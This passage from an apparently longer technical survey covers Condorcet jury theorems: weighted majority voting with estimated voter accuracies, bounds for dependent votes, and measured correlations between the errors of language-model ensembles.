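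*Stability of Weighted Majority Voting under Estimated Weights* (Bai, Wang and colleagues, 2022) gives a related general result. If the estimates are unbiased, the accuracy a group calculates from them equals, on average, the accuracy it achieves. Unbiased has to mean here that voters rated at 0.8 are right 80% of the time on average. The p̃_i have this property if the prior is correct, but the raw frequencies k_i/m_i don't, since a voter with one right answer out of one gets a rating of 1. Bai and colleagues also bound the accuracy lost by using unbiased estimates instead of the true values, and find the loss small and almost independent of the number of voters.

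### Simulations with five voters

Berend and Kontorovich compared the rules in simulations with five voters, records of equal length and 100,000 trials. They kept the group small because even a simple majority does well in a large group of voters who are all somewhat better than chance.

One experiment used accuracies of 0.5025, 0.5074, 0.7368, 0.7728 and 0.9997, chosen to make edge weights perform as badly as possible relative to log-odds weights. With known accuracies, the log-odds rule follows the most accurate voter and errs with probability 0.0003, while a simple majority errs with probability 0.135. With very short records, edge weights did better than estimated log-odds weights, and the Bayesian weights with α = β = 1 did better than both. With about 13 or more past questions, estimated log-odds weights were the best of the three.

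Perfect records probably explain much of this, because a voter with a perfect record gets an infinite weight. After 13 questions, the last voter almost always has a perfect record, while the chance that either of the two middling voters has one is only about 5%. The Bayesian weights give the last voter less influence, because a uniform prior puts little probability on accuracies as high as 0.9997.

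In the other experiment, each trial drew a new set of accuracies from the uniform distribution. The Bayesian weights used the correct prior and performed best at every record length, as the theorem guarantees. Estimated log-odds took about 60 past questions to outperform edge weights, which surprised Berend and Kontorovich.

### Estimating accuracy without an answer key

Often nobody knows the correct answers to past questions either. The voters' agreement with one another can still reveal their accuracies. If both answers are equally accurate to recognise, voters i and j agree with probability

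p_i p_j + (1 − p_i)(1 − p_j) = 1/2 + 2γ_i γ_j.

Three independent voters have accuracies 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7. The first and second agree 74% of the time, the first and third 66%, and the second and third 62%. These rates exceed one half by 0.24, 0.16 and 0.12. Multiplying the first two excesses and dividing by twice the third gives 0.24 × 0.16/(2 × 0.12) = 0.16, which is the square of the first voter's edge over chance, 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4. The agreement rates don't determine the sign of the edge, because voters with accuracies 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 would agree equally often. To fix the sign, one must assume that the voters are, on the whole, better than chance.

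The standard model for this problem dates from a 1979 paper by Dawid and Skene. As Li and Yu describe it, each worker has a table of probabilities for giving each answer when each answer is correct. With two answers and equal accuracy on both, the table reduces to the single number p_i. Dawid and Skene fit the model with the expectation-maximization (EM) algorithm, which can start from the majority answers and then alternates between two steps:

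- Estimate each voter's accuracy from how often the voter's answers match the currently probable ones.
- Recompute the probability of each answer, using log-odds weights based on those accuracies.

The algorithm can converge to a solution that is only locally optimal. Li and Yu propose a simpler method that repeatedly re-estimates the weights in a weighted majority vote. In their experiments, it did at least as well as the leading alternatives and ran about a hundred times faster.

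Gao and colleagues prove that estimating the accuracies well enough leaves the error exponent unchanged. They require the errors in ln p̂_i and ln(1 − p̂_i), added over all voters, to be small compared with Σ D(1/2‖p_i). The share of wrong answers is then at most exp(−(1 + o(1)) Σ D(1/2‖p_i)), with probability tending to 1. Using the estimates changes the likelihood of any pattern of votes by a factor whose logarithm is at most that sum of errors, which is too small to affect the exponent. If the accuracies stay between fixed limits away from 0, 1/2 and 1, the average error per voter must tend to zero, so the result does not cover estimates with a fixed imprecision, however many voters there are.

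Several known methods meet the condition when there are enough questions. One splits the workers at random into three groups and uses how the groups' answers vary together, much as in the three-voter case above. A single EM step from such a starting point achieves the optimal exponent, and Gao and colleagues think this may explain why EM does well in practice.

A simpler method estimates a worker's accuracy p_i using only how often the worker says yes. If yes is correct for a share θ of the questions, that frequency is θp_i + (1 − θ)(1 − p_i), and we can solve for p_i if we know θ. But when yes and no are correct equally often (θ = 1/2), the frequency is 1/2 for every worker, so the method fails in the case that most of the theory assumes.

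### Voters who learn when to abstain

Voters can also judge their own accuracy and stay silent if it seems poor. Karge (2026), in *Epistemic Filtering and Collective Hallucination*, models voters who answer T − 1 practice questions, learn after each whether they were right, and update a Beta distribution for their accuracy. In round T, they vote only if the probability that their accuracy exceeds a chosen level, such as 1/2, is above a threshold. The model is meant for groups of language models, which might give fewer false answers if the unsure ones abstained.

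Let q_i be the probability that voter i takes part, and let M = Σ(2p_i − 1)q_i be the expected margin. Karge proves that

group error ≤ exp(−M² / (2Σ((T − 1)(2p_i − 1)² + 4))).

The bound requires a positive M, accuracies that stay fixed during practice, and answers that are independent across voters and rounds. More practice helps voters judge themselves, but a large T makes the bound worse because the proof treats every practice answer as a new source of uncertainty about the final vote. This is unnecessary because each final vote depends only on that voter's own answers. The final votes are therefore independent, and Hoeffding's inequality directly gives the bound exp(−M²/(2n)). The exponent in this bound is at least four times as large and doesn't get worse with practice.

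In Karge's simulations, half the voters have accuracy 0.35 and half 0.75, with 19 practice questions. With a threshold of one half, a voter takes part only after answering at least ten questions correctly, which happens with probability 0.99 for the better voters and 0.09 for the others. For 50 voters, Karge's bound is 0.83 and the Hoeffding version is 0.25. The actual error is below 1% by the normal approximation, compared with about 27% if everyone votes. The simulations show the same large benefit, except at very high thresholds, where even good voters abstain.

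Karge also states that the error tends to zero as the group grows if p̄ stays a fixed distance above 1/2 and every voter with accuracy of at least 1/2 takes part with some minimum probability. These conditions are not sufficient. If the voters at 0.75 set a strict threshold and vote only 10% of the time, while those at 0.35 always vote, the average accuracy is still 0.55, but the expected margin is negative and the error tends to 1. The argument works when all voters share the same prior and threshold, because better voters are then more likely to take part.

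### When equal weights are safer

A simple majority is safer when records are short and there is good reason to think that nearly everyone beats a coin toss. Using a single past question hurt the example committee because it reversed the votes of anyone who had got that question wrong. The uniform prior also reverses votes after one mistake, because it makes a voter as likely to be worse than chance as better. A prior with α = 7 and β = 3, centred on 0.7, gives weights of 0.98 after one right answer and 0.56 after one wrong answer, so every vote still counts towards the option the voter chose.

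When some voters are much better than others, even poor estimates of their accuracies can be worth using. In *Who Reviews The Reviewers?*, Abramowitz, Lev and Mattei (2022) consider five reviewers with accuracies 0.6, 0.6, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.9. A simple majority is right with probability 0.82, and the optimal rule, which follows the best reviewer, is right with probability 0.9. If a chair with accuracy 0.6 rates each reviewer by how often they would agree with the chair, the ratings are far too close to 1/2, but they put the reviewers in the right order. A vote using the resulting weights is right with probability 0.898. The chair would need an accuracy above 0.962 to get the optimal rule.

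Abramowitz and colleagues report that a simple majority does nearly as well as the optimal rule for some distributions in which every voter's accuracy is above 1/2, but does poorly when some accuracies are below 1/2. In that case, most of the improvement over a simple majority comes from identifying the voters below 1/2.

The best way to treat such voters depends on whether they are honest. Reversing their votes extracts the most information, but Bai and colleagues point out that a malicious voter who has acquired a negative weight can push the group towards the wrong answer by voting for the right one. They therefore recommend ignoring anyone rated below 1/2. A dishonest voter can still build up a good record and then use the extra weight to sway one important decision. A simple majority prevents this because it weights all votes equally.

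## What happens to the bounds when votes are not independent?

Equal weights protect a group from one dishonest voter, but not from evidence that misleads many voters at once. Such evidence makes the votes dependent. Markov's inequality still holds, so the group error is at most the expected value of t raised to the power of the margin. But the next step in deriving the bounds fails, because this expected value is no longer the product of the voters' separate averages and can be much larger.

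### Easy and misleading questions

Suppose a group answers many questions, of which 90% are easy and 10% are misleading. Every voter has accuracy 0.8 on the easy questions and 0.4 on the misleading ones. The voters err independently on any given question, but they can't tell which kind it is. Each voter's overall accuracy is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.76.

For 101 independent voters with accuracy 0.76, the KL bound is 0.00000012. The votes in this group are not independent, and its true error is about 0.098. Its majority is almost never wrong on easy questions, but it is wrong on 98% of the misleading ones. The error is lowest, about 0.082, with 17 voters, and then climbs towards 0.1 because larger groups are wrong on misleading questions even more often.

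The KL bound uses t = 0.562 here. At that value the product of the 101 averages is 0.00000012, but the true expected value is about 18 billion, because misleading questions often produce large negative margins. The true expected value is smallest at t of about 0.96, which gives a valid but weak bound of 0.33.

The KL bound still holds for each question separately. It is about 2 × 10^(−10) for an easy question and 1, the trivial bound, for a misleading one. The average of these bounds over all the questions is 0.1, just above the true error. The mistake was to average the accuracies before applying the bound, which hides the misleading questions that cause nearly all the errors.

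The same reasoning works for any mix of questions and for voters of unequal accuracy. For every s > 0,

group error ≤ (share of questions on which p̄ is below 1/2 + s) + exp(−2ns²).

More voters shrink the exponential term, but not the share of hard questions.

The votes in this example contain more information than a simple majority uses. About 80% of voters choose the right answer to an easy question, and about 60% choose the wrong answer to a misleading one. Someone who knew these figures could accept the majority's answer if it had at least 70 of the 101 votes, and otherwise choose the minority's. This rule errs about 1% of the time, though it oddly prefers an answer with 50 votes to one with 51. Pivato (2017), in *Epistemic democracy with correlated voters*, credits Shapley and Grofman with showing that such rules can beat a simple majority.

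### Ladha's bound

In 1992 Krishna Ladha published a bound that needs only the mean and variance of the number of correct votes. Let d = n(p̄ − 1/2), the amount by which the expected number of correct votes exceeds half. Let σ² be the variance of that number, which is Σ p_i(1 − p_i) plus twice the sum of the covariances over all pairs of voters. In the form that Arrhenius and Markström give, the theorem says that for positive d

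probability of a correct majority ≥ d²/(σ² + d²).

This is the one-sided version of Chebyshev's inequality. When the majority is wrong, the number of correct votes falls short of its expected value by at least d, so for any u > 0, the square of (shortfall + u) is at least (d + u)². The expected value of that square is σ² + u², so by Markov's inequality the group error is at most (σ² + u²)/(d + u)². This bound is smallest at u = σ²/d, where it equals σ²/(σ² + d²).

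For the 101 voters above, this bound on the error is 0.19, about twice the true value. For the example committee, whose votes are independent, it is 0.95/1.95 = 0.487, which is tighter than the KL bound of 0.647. For large groups of independent voters, it is far too pessimistic because it falls only as 1/n.

Now suppose that every voter has accuracy p and every pair of votes has the same correlation ρ. Each covariance is ρp(1 − p), so

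σ² = np(1 − p)(1 + (n − 1)ρ).

For positive ρ, this grows like n², just as d² does. Dividing both by n² shows that the guarantee rises with n towards

(p − 1/2)² / ((p − 1/2)² + ρp(1 − p)).

At p = 0.7 and ρ = 0.1, the limit is 0.04/0.061, or about 0.66. Ladha's bound therefore can't guarantee that a group, however large, matches even the 0.7 accuracy of a single voter, though the group may do much better.

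Negative correlation lowers σ² and so improves the guarantee. When one voter errs, the others are more likely to be right, and the number of correct votes varies less. In an extreme case from Arrhenius and Markström, a bare majority of the voters, picked at random each time, is always right. With 101 voters, each has an accuracy of only 51/101, or about 0.505. Independent voters with that accuracy would produce a wrong majority 46% of the time, but this group never does. The correlation between any two of its votes is just −0.01. (Arrhenius and Markström state that the bound tends to zero in this case. In fact the number of correct votes never varies, so σ² is zero and the bound is 1.)

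### Pairwise correlations do not fix the error

The covariances determine σ² but not how often the majority is wrong. The table shows three groups of three voters, in which every voter has accuracy 0.6 and every pair of votes has correlation zero.

| Correct votes | Independent | Lowest error | Highest error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.064 | 0.16 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.288 | 0 | 0.48 |
| 2 | 0.432 | 0.72 | 0.24 |
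| 3 | 0.216 | 0.12 | 0.28 |
| Majority error | 0.352 | 0.16 | 0.48 |

In the last group, the majority errs more often than a single voter, even though no two votes are correlated. *Majority Correctness in Social Networks* (Braha and de Aguiar, 2026) credits Serguei Kaniovski with raising this problem in 2010.

In large groups too, voters' accuracy and pairwise correlation do not determine the majority's error. In a model that Philip Boland and colleagues introduced in 1989, each voter copies an opinion leader with probability π and otherwise uses their own judgment. *Bridging Dependence* (Karge, 2026) shows that the correlation between two votes is π² if the leader and the voters all have the same accuracy. With π = 0.28, the correlation is 0.079, as in the example with easy and misleading questions, and we can give the voters the same accuracy as in that example, 0.76. When the leader is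 wrong, each voter is still right with probability 0.76 × 0.72, or about 0.55, so the majority of a large enough group is still almost certainly right. The error is about 0.04 for 101 voters and tends to zero as the group grows, whereas in the example with misleading questions it tends to 0.1.

According to the survey by Dietrich and Spiekermann, the error in Boland's model vanishes only if π is below 1 − 1/(2p), which is 0.34 here. Karge converts this kind of threshold into a limit on the correlation, so that results for one model of dependence can be applied to another. Here the limit is 0.117. As the example of misleading questions shows, this limit is reliable only if the correlation comes from an opinion leader.

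If nothing is known about how the votes depend on each other, only a crude bound remains. A wrong majority requires at least n/2 wrong votes, and the group casts n(1 − p̄) wrong votes on average. By Markov's inequality, the group error is at most 2(1 − p̄). A group comes close to this limit if its wrong votes always occur together in a bare majority, so the group can err almost twice as often as its average member.

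### Are independence and competence compatible?

In *Epistemic Democracy with Defensible Premises*, Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012) argue that common causes like the misleading questions are normal. Their example is a government that asks economists in late 2007 whether a recession is coming. Even if the economists never talk to one another, they read the same published data and share theoretical assumptions. If the data make the banks look healthier than they are, most of the economists will make the same mistake.

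The argument takes the form of a dilemma about what a voter's accuracy means:

- Taken over many different questions, an accuracy above one half is plausible, but shared evidence makes the votes dependent.
- Taken for one particular question with all its evidence and circumstances fixed, independence is plausible, but the evidence may be misleading, so there is no reason to assume an accuracy above one half.

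Condorcet's theorem requires voters to be independent and competent under the same definition of accuracy, and Dietrich and Spiekermann conclude that no single definition supports both assumptions. They also find the theorem's conclusion implausible. If each voter has an accuracy of 0.51, for instance, the theorem implies that a majority vote among 100,000 voters would be wrong about once in eight billion decisions.

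When votes are not independent, a majority can err more often than a single voter, even if each voter is right more than half the time on average. In one example, half the questions are easy, with accuracy 0.99, and half are difficult, with accuracy 0.49. A single voter errs 26% of the time. A majority of 101 voters errs 29% of the time, and a majority of 10,001 errs 49% of the time because it gets almost every difficult question wrong.

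Their replacement theorem still assumes that, on any given question, voters are independent and equally accurate. This accuracy varies from question to question, and for every ε > 0, an accuracy of 1/2 + ε must be at least as probable as 1/2 − ε. The theorem then shows that the majority never becomes less accurate as an odd-sized group grows by two voters at a time. The majority's accuracy tends to the probability that voters' accuracy on a question is above 1/2, plus half the probability that it is exactly 1/2.

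For a finite list of possible accuracies, the proof is short once one has Condorcet's theorem. Let a be the share of questions with accuracy 1/2 + ε, and b the share with accuracy 1/2 − ε. If the majority errs with probability e on the easier questions, it errs with probability 1 − e on the harder ones. Together they contribute

ae + b(1 − e) = b + (a − b)e

to the group error. Since e falls as voters join and a is at least b, this contribution can't rise, and it tends to b.

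Making some questions easier can break the condition and still reduce the error. In the earlier example, where the easy questions have accuracy 0.8, the condition fails because no questions at 0.6 balance those at 0.4, and the error rises after 17 voters. If the easy questions had accuracy 0.6 instead, the condition would hold and the error would fall steadily to 0.1, but it would be larger at every group size than with accuracy 0.8.

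In a large group, better evidence therefore helps more than additional voters. Dietrich and Spiekermann use this to defend deliberation and education. Discussion may make votes more alike, but it still helps if it turns misleading questions into easy ones.

### Theorems for dependent votes

Peleg and Zamir (2008) show in *Condorcet Jury Theorem* that the error of dependent voters still vanishes if the standard deviation of the share of correct votes becomes negligible compared with p̄ − 1/2. When the covariances between votes add up to zero or less, it is enough that √n · (p̄ − 1/2) grows without limit, which is also the condition for most independent groups. The error can't vanish if, in the limit, p̄ is less than 1/2 plus the variance of the share of correct votes.

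Peleg and Zamir also construct groups that succeed despite strong positive correlation. Suppose 51 of 101 voters are always right and the other 50 all copy the same coin toss. The majority is never wrong, but Ladha's bound guarantees an accuracy of only 0.51.

Pivato proves a more general theorem that covers many voting rules. For a simple majority, the error vanishes as the group grows if each voter's accuracy exceeds 1/2 by some fixed margin and the average covariance between different voters tends to zero. Each voter may therefore be strongly correlated with a small share of the others. If voters are correlated only with their neighbours in a social network, the theorem applies as long as the average number of neighbours grows more slowly than the group. It even covers some networks with a few very well-connected people, or hubs. But hubs can still make majorities less accurate in finite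 groups. In simulations by Braha and de Aguiar, where voters repeatedly copy or oppose people they meet, networks dominated by hubs produce stronger correlations and less accurate majorities than ring-shaped networks.

A bound based on covariances alone is much weaker than an exponential bound. Take 9,999 voters with accuracy 0.6, each correlated with ten neighbours. The variance is at most 11 times its value under independence, so Ladha's bound on the error is 0.026. If we also know that the correlation arises because the voters form 909 independent groups of 11 whose members always vote alike, we can treat them as 909 independent voters, and the KL bound falls below one in a hundred million.

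Dietrich and Spiekermann distrust theorems that imply huge groups are infallible even when votes are dependent. Pivato's condition rules out the common causes they worry about, since a misleading question affects every pair of voters. In the earlier example, the covariance between any two votes stays at 0.0144 as the group grows. The disagreement is therefore mostly about how correlated real voters' errors are, which one can measure.

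### Measured correlations

Measuring the correlation requires voters who have all answered many of the same questions. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) gave 1,000 questions to nine language models from seven developers. Each question required a choice between two hypotheses, and the majority answer of 100 human annotators counted as correct. Averaged over pairs of models, the correlation between errors was 0.33.

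The majority of the nine models was right on 88.7% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 91.2%. Kohli also simulated independent models with the same error rates at each of three levels of difficulty, and their majority was right on 96.3%. The gap was larger on a task with three possible answers, where the majority of the real models was right on 72% of the questions and that of the simulated models on 94%. All nine models were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 questions in that task, though fewer than one such question would be expected if they were independent.

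Kohli expresses the correlation as an effective number of votes,

n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ),

which is the size of an independent group whose share of correct votes has the same variance. For the task with two answers, it is about 2.5, and adding more models with the same average correlation could never raise it above 1/0.33, or about 3. This number describes the variance, so it doesn't fix the majority's error any more than the pairwise correlations do. Weighting the models by their accuracy didn't improve on the simple majority, and fitting Dawid and Skene's model raised the accuracy only to 89.5%. Both methods treat the votes as independent given the correct answer.

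Human errors were correlated too. Kohli estimates that ten human answers were worth between 4.0 and 5.8 independent ones, depending on the task. Kohli drew answers at random from the pool for each question, so the estimate accounts for some questions being harder for everyone, but not for the tendency of particular people to make the same mistakes.

Replacing weak voters with better ones may increase the correlation between voters' errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found that more accurate models are more likely to share their mistakes. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they had picked among the wrong answers at random.

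*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports an even higher figure, 87%, for models that fail on the same question. A majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, while the best single model was right 90.5% of the time. The paper attributes this gap to correlated errors, but the shared wrong answers are better evidence of correlation than the gap is, because a majority of unequal voters can do worse than its best member even when the votes are independent.

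Correlation also makes unanimous votes less reliable (Sasahara, Naito and Fujie, 2026, *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers*). When five independent voters with accuracy 0.76 all agree, they are wrong 0.3% of the time. With the mix of easy and misleading questions, the error rate rises to 2.7%. Kohli's nine models were unanimous on 319 of the questions with three possible answers, and they were wrong on 9.1% of those.

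Sasahara and colleagues suggest counting how often a panel splits, which doesn't require knowing the correct answers. If the panel splits less often than independent voters would, even after allowing for unequal accuracies and question difficulty, its votes are probably dependent. The size of the shortfall doesn't yet show how strong the dependence is.
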